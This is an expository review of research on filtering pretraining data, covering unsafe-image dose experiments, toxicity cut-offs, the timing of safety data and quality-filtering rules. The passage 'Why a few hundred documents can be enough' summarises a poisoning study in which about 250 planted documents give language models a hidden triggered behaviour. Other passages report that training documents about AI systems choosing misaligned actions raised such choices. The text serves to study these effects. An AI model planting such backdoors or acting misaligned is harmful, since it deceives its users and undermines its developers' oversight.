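The most thorough dose experiment, *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), trained the same image generator on seven sets of captioned images. The team started with 7.94 million images, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images for nine kinds of unsafe content such as violence, nudity and weapons, flagged 96,000 (1.2%). The team removed all the flagged images for one training set and added duplicates of them for two others. They also made three smaller sets, one of which contained a million images, including all 96,000 unsafe ones.

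Every model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps. Each then generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were adversarial, meaning designed to elicit unsafe images. LlavaGuard classified the images.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Dose | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
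| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

In the four large sets, unsafe outputs rose fastest at the lowest doses. Between 0% and 1.2%, each percentage point of dose added about 3.3 points of unsafe outputs. Between 1.2% and 5%, it added 1.3 points, and between 5% and 9.6%, it added only 0.2.

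Duplicates may explain part of this flattening. The set with a dose of 9.6% and 8.6 million images contains the same 96,000 unsafe images as the unmodified set, each appearing almost nine times on average. A model presumably learns less from a ninth copy than from a new image, so 829,000 different unsafe images might have produced a higher rate.

Three other safety classifiers gave different absolute rates, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the model with no unsafe training images, but under all three the rate rose with the share of unsafe images in the training data.

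An increase in unsafe images appeared only under adversarial prompts, where the rate rose from 18.3% when the unsafe share of the training data was 0% to 29.2% when it was 9.6%. On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time. With only about ten such images per model, the test could have missed a small change, but most users would notice no difference.

Removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce image quality. This is unsurprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the data. An average quality score also wouldn't reveal the loss of a small benign subject.

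### Proportion, count and repetition

Two comparisons in the table help separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the training set had 7.9 million images and 26.2% when it had 1 million, so the number alone can't explain the result. At a fixed share of 1.2%, cutting the set from 7.9 million images to 1 million removed seven-eighths of the unsafe images but hardly changed the rate of unsafe outputs (20.6% and 21.5%, not a significant difference). The rate was higher with only 100,000 images, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in such a small set.

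However, the model trained on the higher share of unsafe images also went through its data more times. Each model trained on about 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats, which meant about three passes through the set of 7.9 million and about 26 through the set of 1 million. Both sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, so training on the smaller set included about 2.5 million repeats of unsafe images, compared with 310,000 for the larger set.

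To separate the effect of share from that of repetition, the team trained another model with a 0.6% share of unsafe images for twice as long, so that it was trained on unsafe images about as many times as the 1.2% model had been in a normal run. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8% in the second half of training, measured on a sample of 4,000 prompts. The 1.2% model scored 20.0% on the same prompts. The difference between the two models is small enough to be chance, but the small rise in the second half is good evidence that extra exposure at a fixed share adds little.

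Filtering out a given fraction of the unsafe material should therefore work about equally well on large and small corpora. But the finding is based on one family of image models, and Friedrich and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

### Keeping half of the unsafe images

The 0.6% model is also close to a test of π = 0.5, because its training set contained all the safe images and half of the unsafe ones. After the normal amount of training, the rates on the 4,000 prompts were 15.6% with no unsafe images, 18.4% with half of them and 20.0% with all of them. Half of the unsafe images therefore caused about 63% of the increase. Averaged over the five checkpoints from the second half of the run, the share is 69%.

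These figures are closer to the 71% predicted by the square-root curve than to the 50% expected if harm were proportional to dose, which fits Rathi and Radford's label-flipping results. But the half-dose result comes from a single training run. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the zero-dose model five times with different random seeds, its average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, a wider spread than the difference between using none of the unsafe images and using all of them. The harm from the full set is well established, since each of the five runs at 1.2% averaged about 22%, but the harm from half the set is much less certain.

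### What remains at a dose of zero

The model trained without flagged images still produced unsafe outputs for about one prompt in six, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed many unsafe images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues kept only the images that all four classifiers labeled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the set. The rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. A model trained on 1.5 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard labeled safe had a higher rate, 23.1%.

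The paper concludes that the model can compose unsafe images from parts it learned from safe ones. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained for safety lowered the rate of unsafe images to 9.6%, a bigger improvement than any filter in the experiment achieved at the natural share of unsafe data.

The measured share of unsafe data also depends on which of the four classifiers labels it. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the images, while LlamaGuard-3 flagged 12.8% of the same images. A developer who reads 1.2% off the curve and applies it to a corpus labelled by another classifier could be wrong by a factor of ten.

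The shape of the curve varied by category too. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original set, but a dose of 1.2% raised the share of outputs showing weapons by only 0.8 percentage points, and higher doses added nothing more. Nudity made up 27.9%, and its share of outputs rose by 1.8 points at a dose of 1.2%, then by only another 0.5 by 9.6%. For violence, the increase was 0.5 points at 1.2% and 2.1 at 9.6%. This is partly because the team spread the duplicates evenly over the categories, which raised the share of violent images about sixfold and that of nude images less than fourfold. Even so, thinning out unsafe images probably helps much more for some categories than for others, which is a reason to set π by category.

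Later training removed much of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. Unsafe outputs rose in every model, by 8.7 points for the zero-dose model and 6.0 for the 1.2% model, so the gap between the two shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic images of any kind, including unsafe ones.

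### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

In the classic threshold sweep for text, described in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages. They filtered the data for each with a different cut-off, removing documents that scored above it on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, and also fine-tuned each one to detect hate speech and to answer questions. The table gives average percentage changes relative to the unfiltered model.

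| Cut-off | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Stricter cut-offs made the models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores. The model trained on the remaining data was the best at recognising toxicity, and its toxic output was 15.6% higher than the unfiltered model's.

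In the sweep, removing the most toxic 2.3% of the data did not change toxic output. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.3 removed a quarter of the data, all with middling scores, and accounted for more than half of the total reduction in toxic output. A flattening curve predicts this, since removing a little toxic text makes no difference while plenty remains. For toxicity, then, a filter that keeps most middling documents loses much of the possible benefit.

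*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested in a smaller experiment whether such reductions come just from training on less text. It removed the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from the training data of small language models. Measured social bias fell significantly and performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less.

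Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output right after pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests what happens when developers then try to make the model less toxic. Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text, plus enough text from the forum 4chan to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models at each percentage.

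Their main method of detoxification was *steering*. They looked for parts of the model whose activity differed between toxic and harmless text, and pushed that activity towards the harmless side while the model generated text. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and prompting the model to use respectful language. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

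| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the clean one after every treatment, though only slightly after ordinary fine-tuning. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting text, especially the one trained on 4chan. But weak steering did little damage to the 4chan model and still gave it a lower toxicity score than strong steering gave the clean one. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and rose again at higher shares.

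The Harvard team's explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples doesn't represent toxicity separately from unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In support of this, simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity detected toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The average gain was small, about one percentage point, but it was larger in the parts of the model that best separated toxic text, which are the parts that steering uses.

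They also attacked the models with prompts optimised to defeat their safeguards. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This is the best evidence that removing all toxic text has a drawback, but it only weakly supports a ramp. The 4chan text was flagrantly toxic, which is the kind a ramp removes. If a model needs clear examples to form the concept of toxicity, the ramp keeps the wrong ones. The result also probably does not extend to weapons knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from tendencies.

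### When unsafe text arrives in training

A developer who keeps some unsafe text also has to decide when the model trains on it. Random sampling normally spreads it evenly over the training run.

Tice and colleagues tested how the amount and timing of generated documents about AI systems behaving badly affect a model. When these documents made up about 1% of the data throughout training, the model chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% without them. The documents made no difference on questions from sources they didn't cover. After the usual training to be helpful and safe, the model trained with the documents behaved better than the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues think this may be the same effect that the Harvard team found with 4chan text.

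The benefit disappeared when the models trained on the documents only late in training. Before post-training, the late documents changed the models' behaviour more, even though there were only a tenth as many, and the added misalignment persisted through post-training. This suggests that the same text can help or harm depending on when a model trains on it. But the team trained only one model for each setting and says it can't fully explain the pattern.

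Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared four training schedules for models with 1.7 billion parameters. One model trained only on safe text. The other three also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful web text that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, starting at the beginning or after 20% or 60% of training. Before any instruction training, and with ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. Starting after 20% or 60% gave the best results.

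This supports the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful subjects, but not that it needs the original harmful documents. The schedules also differed in how much rewritten text each model received. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount can't fully explain the results, because the model that received the most wasn't the safest.

Text at the end of pretraining can have an effect that ordinary tests miss. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave copies of a partly trained model different final batches of 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training so far. One batch was web text. Another contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, each with a critique or a corrected version. After identical instruction training, the two models refused harmful requests about equally often. After both went through the same DPO training, which wasn't about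 safety, the web-text model's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points and the other's by 24.

When Lu and colleagues put the safety text before a batch of web text instead of after it, the safety text gave much less protection. The effect almost vanished when the batch was only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training. These results concern unsafe text with corrections attached, so they don't support saving unlabelled borderline documents for the end of training. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that doing so could be harmful.

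### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

One well-known result seems to contradict the finding that proportion matters more than count. In a *poisoning attack*, someone plants documents in the training data to give a model a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025; UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute) tested such attacks on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

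Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to produce a hidden behaviour in models of every size they tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents weren't enough. In the largest models, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training data. When they planted examples in fine-tuning data, the result again depended on the number of examples rather than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the hidden behaviour.

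The two findings are probably compatible, because safe documents compete with unsafe ones in one case and not in the other. Suppose that *u* unsafe documents and *v* safe ones are relevant to a certain kind of prompt. A model that imitates its training data will respond unsafely in about

*u*/(*u* + *v*)

of cases. For a broad tendency such as rudeness, *v* is large and grows with the corpus, so the result depends on the proportion. A trigger phrase appears in no ordinary document, so *v* is zero, and the fraction is 1 however large the corpus is. The model only needs enough examples to learn the connection at all, and that number could be fairly constant.

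The same formula may explain the shape of the image curve. Few safe images show the content requested in adversarial prompts, so *v* is small, and even a modest number of unsafe images makes up a large part of the relevant data. Adding more unsafe images then changes the fraction less and less. Neither team tested this simplified explanation.

Hazardous facts seem to lie in between. Gu and colleagues expressed their threshold for learning a fact as a frequency, and it was about 14 times lower for a model ten times larger. If the larger model also trains on ten times as much text, as Souly and colleagues' larger models did, the minimum number of copies falls by only about 30%. The two results therefore roughly agree when models and datasets grow together. They agree less well when only the dataset grows, because Souly and colleagues' attacks worked about equally well when they trained their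 two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text.

A minimum of 250 planted documents would work like the minimum number of copies a model needs to learn a fact, so random inclusion could block a small group of planted documents but not a large one. A developer rarely knows the size of the group or the minimum. Planted documents don't have to look harmful, so either kind of filter may miss them.

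### What a small inclusion probability buys

Friedrich and colleagues summarised their results with a formula for the percentage of unsafe outputs at a dose of *p* percent:

16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16).

The curve starts at 16.6% and levels off at about 27%. It reaches half its total rise at a dose of 1.2%, which is also the dose in the original images. It fits the seven results well, but a good fit was almost guaranteed because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the seven sets have only four different doses. A square-root curve fitted somewhat less well.

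The next table uses both curves to estimate how much of the harm from unsafe data remains after random thinning. "Harm" means the increase in unsafe outputs above the rate with no unsafe training data.

| Starting dose | π | Harm left, fitted curve | Harm left, square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 0.5 | 92% | 72% |
| 9.6% | 0.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 9.6% | 0.01 | 6% | 11% |
| 1.2% | 0.5 | 62% | 71% |
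| 1.2% | 0.1 | 13% | 32% |
| 1.2% | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |

Thinning achieves little when a corpus starts on the flat part of the curve. At a starting share of 9.6%, the fitted curve implies that removing half of the unsafe images prevents only 8% of the harm, and removing nine-tenths prevents half. The developer would need to remove nearly all the unsafe images to get most of the benefit, and a cut-off does that more directly.

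At a starting dose of 1.2% and π = 0.1, 13% of the harm remains under the fitted curve and 32% under the square-root curve. The experiment can't show which curve is right because it included no doses between 0% and 0.6%. A ramp with small inclusion probabilities would put a typical corpus in this range. For a developer choosing π, a few training runs at doses of 0.1% and 0.3%, each repeated with several seeds, would be more useful than any further results at 5% or 10%.

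The estimates treat all exposure as harmful, which is wrong for toxicity if the model will later go through steering or DPO, because the Harvard results favour keeping some toxic text in that case. But a developer who wants a model to recognise toxicity can choose clear examples and control how many there are, whereas a ramp leaves in text with borderline classifier scores. The developer can also add context, as Sam and colleagues did by using harmful text rewritten to explain the danger. Many of Tice and colleagues' most effective documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it.

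## Direct comparisons of cut-offs and random selection in quality filtering

None of the safety experiments described so far trained one model with a cut-off and another with probabilistic inclusion based on the same scores. The closest direct comparisons come from research on text quality, which aims to pick informative or well-written pages from a web crawl. Unlike harm scores, higher quality scores are better, so a cut-off keeps the pages above it, and probabilistic inclusion makes higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept.

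Quality filters also discard much more text. Most of those in this section remove more than three-quarters of it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' safety filters removed less than a tenth.

### GPT-3's random threshold

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes in an appendix how OpenAI filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied much of the model's training data. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page if a random number was larger than 1 − *s*. The random numbers came from a Pareto distribution with α = 9, in which small values are common and large ones rare.

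OpenAI used the Pareto generator in NumPy, a standard software library. It produces numbers from 0 upwards, whereas the textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1 and would have let every page through. The chance that a NumPy draw is larger than *x* is (1 + *x*)^−α. Putting in *x* = 1 − *s* gives the inclusion probability:

π(*s*) = (2 − *s*)^−9.

| Score | π with α = 9 | π with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
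| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The chance of keeping a page never reaches 0, so many low-scoring pages can get through when most pages score badly. If 10,000 pages scored 1 and 900,000 scored 0, the filter would keep all of the first group and about 1,760 of the second. Those low-scoring pages would make up 15% of the filtered text.

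OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some unlike the curated text. It chose α = 9 to match the classifier's scores on WebText, one of the curated collections. *The Pile* (2021), a public training dataset, reused the rule with α = 3 because that setting kept 24% of the pages, the amount of text the project needed.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, points out that the GPT-3 paper gives no detailed analysis of its filter's effects. Gao applied the same rule with six values of α, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each filtered set. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose with moderate filtering, then fell as filtering became stricter. On almost every task, the strictest filter wasn't the best one.

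Gao's explanation is that the classifier measures resemblance to a particular collection, and strict filtering favours pages that superficially resemble it over pages that are actually good. The share of text resembling books stayed about the same until the filter discarded roughly 60% of the pages, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Letting in a few low-scoring pages at random did not prevent the strict filter from losing whole kinds of useful text. All six settings used this random rule, so the experiment can't show whether a cut-off would have done worse.

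### Cut-offs on a noisy score

OpenAI's curve was fairly arbitrary. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, derive the inclusion probabilities from a goal instead. The developer chooses a target collection, such as Wikipedia and books, and tries to select documents with the same mix of text from a larger pool. Their method, DSIR, estimates how likely a document's words and word pairs would be in the target (*p*) and in the pool (*q*), and gives the document an *importance weight*:

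*w* = *p*/*q*.

Drawing documents from the pool in proportion to *w* gives a sample with the target's mix, because *q* × *p*/*q* = *p*. Horvitz–Thompson weights do the reverse, correcting a distorted sample so that it represents the original population.

DSIR draws a fixed number of documents, *k*, without picking any of them twice. It does this by adding random noise to each document's ln *w* and keeping the *k* highest totals. The noise is *Gumbel noise*, which a computer generates as −ln(−ln *U*), where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. To see why this works, write *E* for −ln *U*, which behaves like a random waiting time. The total is then

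ln *w* − ln *E* = −ln(*E*/*w*),

so the highest totals belong to the documents with the shortest waits *E*/*w*. A document with twice the weight arrives at twice the rate, and its chance of arriving first is its share of the total weight. In a large pool, the *k*-th document arrives at an almost fixed time *c*, so each document's inclusion probability is about

π = 1 − e^(−*cw*).

Importance resampling therefore applies a cut-off to a noisy score, as does GPT-3's rule, which uses Pareto noise. Removing the noise leaves an ordinary hard threshold, so the noise's effect is easy to test.

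Xie and colleagues ran two such tests, selecting passages from the 1.6 billion in The Pile. In the first, they further trained an existing language model on 25 million passages chosen to suit each of eight specialist tasks, such as classifying biomedical papers or product reviews. In the second, they trained small models from scratch on 51 million passages chosen to resemble Wikipedia and books, and tested them on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. In both, they fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it. The table gives average scores out of 100.

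| Score | Rule | Specialist tasks | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uniform random | 82.6 | 80.3 |
| Classifier | GPT-3's Pareto rule | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Classifier | Importance resampling | 83.2 | not tested |
| Classifier | Highest scores | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| DSIR weights | Importance resampling | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| DSIR weights | Highest weights | not tested | 81.4 |

With the classifier, the cut-off did best, beating GPT-3's rule on all eight GLUE tasks and seven of the eight specialist ones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the rule's Pareto noise was too strong, since a sample of the text it selected looked too mixed. They also note that part of The Pile had already been through the same kind of filter, which may be why filtering it again did no better than uniform random selection on GLUE.

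With DSIR's own weights, the random draw beat the cut-off by 0.9 points, but the whole advantage comes from three of the eight tasks, and the cut-off did better on four of the other five. Together, the two tests suggest that the amount of noise and the quality of the score matter more than whether a rule is random at all.

### What happens with only the highest scores

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *QuRating*. They had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They then trained a smaller model on these judgments and used it to rate a corpus of 260 billion tokens. For each quality, they selected 30 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection.

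Their random rule draws documents with weights proportional to e^(*s*/τ), where *s* is the rating and τ is a *temperature* that the developer sets. They use the same Gumbel method as DSIR. As τ approaches 0, the rule becomes a hard threshold, and as τ grows, it approaches uniform random selection. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the models comes from the slope of π.

The best slope was very gentle. The next table gives estimated inclusion probabilities, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve and the documents are equally long.

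| Rating, in standard deviations from the average | Highest ratings only | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| −1 | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 100% | 45% | 26% |

At τ = 2, even a document rated far above average has only about a one-in-four chance of being selected, but this setting produced much better models than a cut-off. Accuracy below is the average percentage over ten tasks. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is measured here on a random sample from the unfiltered corpus.

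| Quality rated | Accuracy, highest only | Accuracy, τ = 2 | Perplexity, highest only | Perplexity, τ = 1 | Perplexity, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 42.6 | 45.0 | 11.09 | 9.04 | 8.90 |
| Facts and trivia | 41.3 | 46.2 | 10.91 | 9.08 | 8.91 |
| Educational value | 40.2 | 46.7 | 11.22 | 9.08 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 42.6 | 46.0 | 11.28 | 9.11 | 8.93 |

Uniform random selection scored 45.0 on accuracy and 8.96 on perplexity, so the cut-off was worse than ignoring the ratings. The cut-off did worst with educational value, which was the most useful rating at τ = 2.

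A control experiment suggests that the damage comes mostly from training on a narrow slice of the corpus, whether the documents in it are rated high or low. When Wettig and colleagues kept only the lowest-rated documents, perplexity was between 10.90 and 11.28, almost exactly the same as when they kept only the highest-rated ones. They also sampled with τ = 2 and the ratings reversed, which made low-rated documents somewhat more likely to be selected. The extra low-rated text did hardly any harm by this measure, since perplexity stayed within 0.02 of uniform selection.

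The cut-off also magnified the rater's mistakes and preferences. Some documents with high educational ratings were about schools and universities but didn't teach anything. In a separate collection of personal and business web pages, the researchers sampled a tenth of the pages by their expertise rating at τ = 2. This kept 24% of the pages by postdoctoral researchers and 6% of those by florists. Keeping only the highest-rated pages made such differences far larger. This supports the earlier argument that random inclusion gives some protection when a score misranks a whole group.

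The cut-off may have failed so badly here, after doing well in Xie and colleagues' classifier tests, because the models were tested differently. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their models on each task, which could make up for gaps in the earlier training, whereas Wettig and colleagues gave theirs at most 15 examples in the prompt. Strictness can't be the reason, because Wettig and colleagues kept about 12% of their corpus, while Xie and colleagues kept only 2% or 3% of theirs.

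*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 22 selection methods. It adds only a little here because it usually gave each score its own selection rule. For *Ask-LLM*, the researchers scored each passage by the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether it is useful for training, and kept the highest-scoring passages. For *density*, they measured how many similar passages the corpus contains and sampled at random, favouring rare kinds of text. Trained on a tenth of the corpus, a model with 800 million parameters performed like one with 1.5 billion when they used Ask-LLM, 802 million with density sampling and 713 million with uniform selection. The gap between Ask-LLM and density sampling could come from either the scores or the rules. The one test that separates the two, reported in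 a footnote, found that cut-offs on the density score performed poorly because they lost coverage.

The Ask-LLM prompt also requires a passage to contain no harmful, racist or sexist content, so the method is partly a safety filter, although these results measure ordinary abilities. Google used a variant to reweight the training data for its Gemma 3 models, so soft rules are still in use. Sachdeva and colleagues also tried asking language models for numerical grades instead, but found that the grades for borderline passages were noisy and hard to sample from. A ramp would have the same problem, because it relies on small differences between borderline scores.

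### Matching good text or removing bad text

The most informative recent comparison is by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained models with 350 million parameters on text from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus large enough that they could discard most of it without repeating the rest. For one set of models, they trained a classifier to tell a small reference set of good text from ordinary web pages, and kept the top-scoring fraction of the pages. For the other, they used CRISP, an importance-sampling method that groups the web pages into clusters and samples from them to match the mix of clusters in the reference set.

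When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of 3 million questions and answers, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca's text better, but the cut-off produced models that answered more questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a science test. When the reference set was ARC-Easy itself, importance sampling did better on both measures.

This is because the two methods target different mixtures of text. Suppose the web and the reference set each contain three kinds of text, in the made-up proportions below. An ideal classifier ranks text by the ratio in the fourth column, which is also DSIR's importance weight.

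| Kind of text | Web | Reference set | Ratio | Importance sampling | Top 40% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary prose | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 40% | 75% | 0% |
| Clear explanations | 10% | 50% | 5 | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Importance sampling copies the reference set, including its junk. The cut-off removes the junk and keeps the other kinds in their original web proportions. In symbols, if *r* is the ratio and *t* the cut-off, the filtered text has the density of the reference set multiplied by a weight proportional to

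1/*r* if *r* ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The cut-off filters the reference set as well as the web. A model trained this way is bad at predicting the parts of the reference set that look like ordinary web pages, but those parts may be of little use for answering questions. Nait Saada and colleagues checked the effect on prediction by splitting a reference set into ten groups by score. As they made the cut-off stricter, their models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one.

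They also showed that a cut-off can improve on the reference set. They built a very large reference set from the top 20% of the web corpus, then used it to train a second classifier and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% answered 53.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the large reference set.

Very high scores weren't always best, though. When the researchers trained models on separate slices of the score range, those trained on mid-scoring text predicted the top 5% better than those trained on the top 5% itself. They suggest that mid-scoring text may be more varied, which fits Wettig and colleagues' results.

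CRISP and the classifier score text differently, so this isn't a pure test of random selection against a cut-off. But the explanation doesn't depend on that difference, because even with a single score, importance sampling would reproduce the reference set and a cut-off would remove whatever resembles the web more than the reference set. Cut-offs also have a practical argument in their favor. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes trying methods that explicitly match a target distribution, but choosing to rank documents and keep the top 10% of tokens because this was simpler and easier to scale.

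### Training without a filter

All of these methods choose the best text for a limited training budget. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked what happens when data is scarce and computing power isn't. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
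| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English text | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for as long as their resources allowed, repeating the data many times if necessary, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that training on the unfiltered sample would ever give better results than training on any of the four looser filtered versions. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions once training was long enough.

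The DCLM-Baseline version contained only about 14 million tokens, which might have put it at an unfair disadvantage. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens from the same filter, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

On larger samples, models needed disproportionately more training before the filter stopped helping. A model with 1 billion parameters began to do better with unfiltered text than with RefinedWeb after about one pass through the sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models, of up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes. Extrapolating from these results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would be better for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest recent training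 runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The estimate assumes that the trend continues to a dataset 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the exact number means little. For now, quality filters still save a lot of computing power.

The researchers then deliberately added junk documents to the training data. Documents made of random strings did little damage to the larger models. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with documents whose words had been shuffled than without them, except in the most extreme case, where they outnumbered the normal text eight to one and training stopped before the model caught up. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, and a large enough model can apparently learn from this without starting to write shuffled sentences.

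Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more damaging than junk, because a model trained on many statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that falsehood. In their small check of web pages related to test questions, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

All five filters are fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't directly test random selection. It does suggest that quality filtering is a low-risk setting in which to try it. If large models can train on junk without getting worse, or even benefit from it, a random rule that lets some junk through does them very little harm.

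### Applying the results to safety

Low-quality text is mostly useless, so a filter that lets some of it through wastes computing power. Hazardous text, however, can be accurate, well written and very useful to someone with bad intentions. A clear laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus might get an excellent quality score. Developers remove such text because the model would learn from it. The finding that larger models extract more from poor text therefore adds to Rathi and Radford's concern about what much larger models might learn from hazardous text that a filter lets through.

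In these studies, random selection helped mainly by keeping a wide range of text in the training data. A safety cut-off narrows that range little overall, but Wettig and colleagues' results suggest that if it leaves only a narrow range of text on a heavily filtered subject such as virology, that text would make a poor training set.

The slopes that work for quality are also much too gentle for safety. At τ = 2, documents two standard deviations below average were still about a sixth as likely to be in the training data as those two standard deviations above. GPT-3's rule would instead remove too much. Reversed for a harm score, it becomes π(*s*) = (1 + *s*)^−9, which would discard more than half of the documents that score 0.1 and about 61% of the benign documents in the example corpus.

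Importance resampling may seem better suited, because a developer could aim for the mix of text found in benign documents. If *h* is the true share of harmful documents at a given score, the importance weight is proportional to 1 − *h*, so the developer would keep each document with probability 1 − *h*. In the example corpus, this means keeping 99.9% of band A, 98% of B, 80% of C, 40% of D and 5% of E.

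| Rule | Harmful documents kept | Benign loss |
|---|---|---|
| Importance resampling towards benign text | 8,713 | 8,713 |
| Cut-off at 0.6 | 7,100 | 4,250 |

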